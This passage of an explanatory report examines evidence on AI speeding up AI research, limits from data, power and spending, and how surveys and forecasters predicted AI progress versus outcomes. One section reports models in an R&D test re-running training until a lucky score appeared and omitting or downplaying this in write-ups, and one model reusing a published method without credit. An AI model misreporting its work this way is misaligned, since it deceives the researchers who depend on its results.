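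The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. If researchers' work had an exponent of 0.7 in the formula instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take less than five times as much work, and with 0.3 it would take about 39 times as much. Self-reports are also unreliable, since METR's programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. A twelvefold speed-up would also require AI to help with nearly everything. If a tenth of a researcher's work, such as deciding what to try next, takes as long as before, the overall speed-up can't exceed tenfold.

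Models also did badly when directly tested on choosing and developing new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time.

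Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15%. Sol's method also seems to have relied on earlier methods that were available to the model.

Both models then exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher who delegates such a project has to check every result, which uses up some of the time saved.

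Newer models did better but did not match the human result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method, without mentioning the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments failed. So both coming up with a research idea and carrying it out are difficult.

This test covered only one invention, which was chosen because it had worked. Owen and Bye also did not test human researchers, most of whom would not match a good published paper either if given a few weeks and the same computing power. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion with two case studies, in which agents worked for six days on the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected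 the results.

These tests are compatible with METR's assessment, because AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR itself found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Much of the work in AI research can be scored clearly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Faster code lets researchers test more ideas with the same chips.

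The amount of code written is a poor measure of how much AI helps research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the effect is modest or the tenfold one that Cotra describes.

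### Data, power and money

The supply of human writing is one possible limit. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would have trained on all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Running out may matter less than it sounds, because the formula with the corrected constants predicts that going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.02. However, nobody fitted the formula to training runs that large.

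Models can also generate training data. DeLong argues in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens* that general-purpose models degrade when they learn from their own output, whereas game-playing programs benefit from it because the rules are so strict. This is a good argument about essays, but in mathematics and programming a proof checker or a set of tests can discard bad output, much as the rules of Go determine who won. A shortage of data is therefore likely to widen the performance gap between tasks with checkable answers and those without, rather than stop progress altogether.

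DeLong also lists chip factories, power grids and cost as constraints. Chip production is still growing fast. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, rose to about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and their combined computing power doubled in three months. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, that quarter's shipments would need 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. New power stations and grid connections take years to build, so electricity could become a tighter limit than chips.

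Even without a shortage, the largest training runs can't keep growing faster than the total supply of computing power for long. If that supply grows 2.6-fold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, their share of it rises by about half each year. If the largest run used 5% of the supply one year, the largest run five years later would use about 43%, leaving much less for customers and experiments.

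Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, with better methods and data as other important factors. On that view, progress depends mostly on spending, which has risen quickly. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Revenue from customers has so far justified much of the increase. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026.

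Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too. But at fourfold growth a year, Anthropic's $40 billion would become $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three, roughly a twelfth of the American economy. Unless AI earns money on that scale, growth in compute will have to slow before 2030, and further progress will depend more on finding better methods with the chips companies already have.

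## What forecasters expected and what happened

Between 2015 and 2026, most researchers and professional forecasters expected language models to improve more slowly than they did, and their forecasts about mathematics were sometimes wrong by decades. Several famous people made the opposite mistake, often by expecting AI to replace workers soon after it could do part of their job.

### An argument about "strong AI" in 2015

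In 2015, users of a web forum argued about Karpathy's text generator, which imitated Shakespeare and Linux code without making much sense. One user had posted it as evidence that strong AI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities, might be near. Another agreed, reasoning that a network that could generate text might one day generate working code, and even modify its own.

Others replied that one person had been playing with well-known techniques, and that the output only looked like code. Another commenter thought these critics were expecting too much of the network. It had been trained on a long stream of code without any examples of what the programs did, and a person who knew nothing about programming might not learn much more from the same material. Bender and Koller made a similar point about Java five years later.

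Karpathy agreed with the sceptics. In a 2012 blog post, he had written that human-level intelligence was "really, really far away". But he had also been too pessimistic about a much narrower task in 2011, when he guessed that programs would struggle to exceed 80% on an image recognition test and might at best reach 85 to 90%. By 2015 the best score was 95%.

Nobody defined "near", so we can't score the argument. The supporter's guess about code came true, though models took about six years to write simple working programs and about ten to become reliable coding agents.

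### The 2016 survey of researchers

Surveys that ask for dates are easier to check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

The survey asked when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Half the questions asked for the probability of success within fixed periods, such as 10, 25 and 50 years. The other half asked when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

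| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | About 2023, roughly on time |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2021, about three years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2023, about three years early |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | No clear case by December 2026 |
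| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025, about 25 years early |

The dates in the last column involve some judgment. OpenAI's Codex could write short sorting programs in 2021, but it had seen many of them in its training data, while the survey described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. For the essay, the table uses GPT-4, which got the top grade on an American history exam that includes essays. Few researchers answered each question, with 27 forecasting the bestseller and 42 the essay.

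At least one forecast was too early rather than too late. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, two years before they expected good translation, but no robot could fold laundry that well and that fast by then.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checked the milestones in early 2023. By its count, the researchers had expected nine to have happened by then, and ten had. It also gives their forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

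The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone sooner by the same factor, so their overall timing was about right. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, so they seem to have been only slightly better than that at predicting which milestones would come first. A check in 2023 also could not detect their largest errors, which were about mathematics they thought was decades away.

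### How the expected date of human-level AI moved

The 2016 survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Researchers have answered similar questions several times.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
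| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their definition was easier to meet because a machine only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The 2019 figure is from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the last two are from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

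Researchers' median date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier in one year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Many of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move as far. Even so, the 13-year change probably exaggerates how much researchers had changed their minds.

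Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts more than a year of progress does. In a 2023 survey, people asked by what year human-level AI would have a given chance of existing expected it in 17 years, while those asked how likely it was by a given year expected it in 34. When the question was about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*, the median answer was 2116. That is almost 70 years later than the answer for tasks, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates depend on how analysts choose to fit and combine the answers.

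A median of 2047 is therefore best read as a sign of the general mood. The answers about more specific milestones are more useful, and those about mathematics were far off. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from December 2024. According to the rest of its title, researchers now expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but their median date for the mathematics problem was about 2054, slightly later than before.

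Less than two years after that survey, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November 2026. Alpöge contributed some of the main ideas in the Riemann proof, so it would not count under the survey's wording, which specified a solution "without more input from humans". Even so, researchers who expected to wait three decades clearly did not foresee anything close to these results so soon.

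### A forecasting contest on school mathematics

Professional forecasters had already underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest with cash prizes on the forecasting site Hypermind. For one question, forecasters predicted the best score on the MATH benchmark in each of the next four years. At the time, the best model scored about 7%.

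The forecasters predicted about 13% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50% just before that deadline. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they forecast 57% and the actual score was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly classify deliberately altered pictures.

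Such misses happen partly because benchmark scores rarely rise in a straight line. On the hypothetical hard test used earlier to explain Epoch AI's index, a model's score goes from 2% to 12% and then to 50% as its capability rises by two equal steps. A forecaster who sees the first rise of 10 points and expects another will predict 22%, which is too low even though the underlying progress has not accelerated.

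Minerva's result also depended on methods that researchers published only during the year the forecast covered, such as having the model write out its working. The forecasters could hardly have foreseen these methods in detail.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters kept underestimating progress even after several years of such surprises. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel.

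| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
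| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a person would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

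Todd gives two reasons for the misses on that list. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the new rate continued. Todd also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The review has some weaknesses. Most of the large misses are on tests of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and models improved fastest. The conclusion also suits Todd's argument from March 2025 that AI could match people at most work by 2030. However, Todd reports personal misses too, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Only one of Todd's forecasts, a median of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may prove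 too high, and the likely outcome is still within Todd's stated range.

Experts on the panel were more hopeful about mathematics than the surveyed researchers, but they also expected to wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would mean about 6% in 2026. Events with a 6% chance sometimes happen, so this result alone doesn't prove the panel wrong. The experts disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

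Even a specialist's forecast can become outdated within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the best model at the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because recent growth had been faster than that trend, Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

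By 5 March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, so models had already covered about half the distance to the original forecast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra now expected the horizon on software tasks like METR's to exceed 100 hours by December, which would require it to double about every three months, faster than METR's estimate of 131 days. Nobody can score the original forecast precisely, because METR's tasks stopped giving reliable estimates above 16 hours.

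Employees of AI companies have been surprised too. Stephanie Chan, one of 1,171 employees who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes being "surprised again and again" despite repeatedly updating predictions. A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised about equally often by slow and fast progress, so repeated surprise in one direction suggests that each update was too small. The statement asked for tools to slow AI down, though, so people alarmed by progress were more likely to sign it.

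### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Some of the most widely quoted predictions were too early. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Instead, the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage.

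These figures come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks about a dozen prominent predictions. By August it had settled five of them, and graded four as misses:

- Hinton's prediction about radiologists.
- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- The prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write 90% of code.
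- The prediction by Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

Hinton's advice was clearly wrong, but the number of radiologists doesn't directly show whether AI could do better than them. By 2021, programs could match radiologists at finding certain conditions on certain scans. Hospitals still needed people to compare scans with a patient's history, advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Doctors may also order more scans if AI makes them quicker to read.

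Amodei's forecast was wrong by much less. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. It did not, but in 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. This roughly fits Todd's rule of waiting up to three times as long as company leaders suggest, at least at Anthropic, though other firms use AI much less.

Altman's forecast that agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce is harder to judge. Programmers were already paying for coding agents on a large scale in 2025, but Willison thinks the agents became reliable enough for daily use only that November. Whether the forecast was right depends on how strictly one judges it.

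The ledger's one hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He gave it a chance of at least 16%, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with him, gave it 8%. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth, but grading his forecast as a "hit" makes it look more confident than it was.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. In its month-by-month scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and then improves itself to far beyond human ability within the year. They later stressed that 2027 was only the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were later.

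*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

At a pace of 65%, something the scenario places 13 months after publication would take 20 months. The scenario places the automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, so it would move to about December 2027 at that pace, or to about August 2027 at 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later date, because computing power and the number of researchers may grow more slowly in future.

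The results behind the average varied widely. In the scenario, models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real bug fixes, rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas companies in the scenario reached that level in June.

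The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories first. Averaging them individually gives a pace of 75%, and the median pace was 84%. For METR's time horizons, progress was 4% faster than the path their model implied, but only 66% as fast as the path on the published graph, which contained an error. They were grading their own work, but they published every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet that others can check. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, including its description of AI assistants that struggled to attract many users.

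The scenario later turned out to be too slow on one important measure, AI's contribution to AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged this contribution to be behind schedule. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up by November a less than 4% chance.

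Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. This forecast depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, which outsiders can't check. If that guess is too high, the forecast is too early. The forecasters also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling.

### Why reviews of forecasts disagree

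Todd found that almost everyone expected too little progress, while four out of five settled forecasts in the ledger were graded as missed because they predicted too much. Both findings can be right because they are based on different forecasts. The ledger mostly contains predictions that attracted attention, and a cautious forecast, such as one that AI will solve a famous mathematics problem in 2054, attracts little. Todd mainly used forecasts about measures with exact scores, and AI companies train their models hard for such tasks.

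Surveys have selection problems too. Grace and colleagues found that researchers working in industry were 61% as likely as average to answer the 2023 survey, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People inside AI companies can see unreleased models, so a survey with few of them may miss upcoming advances, but they also have financial reasons to be optimistic. Few respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the survey.

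Some forecasts combine so many events that they will be hard to score. *Introducing LEAP*, an announcement about the expert panel, reports a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, though a reader argued that it misreported the experts' answers. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. AI might do two of these things by 2030 and not the others, and the forecasters would then have to decide which scenario had come closest.

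The largest source of confusion is the difference between what AI can do and how widely people use it. In their surveys, Grace and colleagues deliberately asked about what AI can do. The 2023 version counted a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not anyone chose to, so a single convincing demonstration would be enough. Hinton's advice about training doctors, by contrast, depended on hospitals across a whole country changing how they worked.

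Measured by revenue and work tasks, use has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but from a low level. Todd and most other forecasters predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and as of October 2026 it had not.
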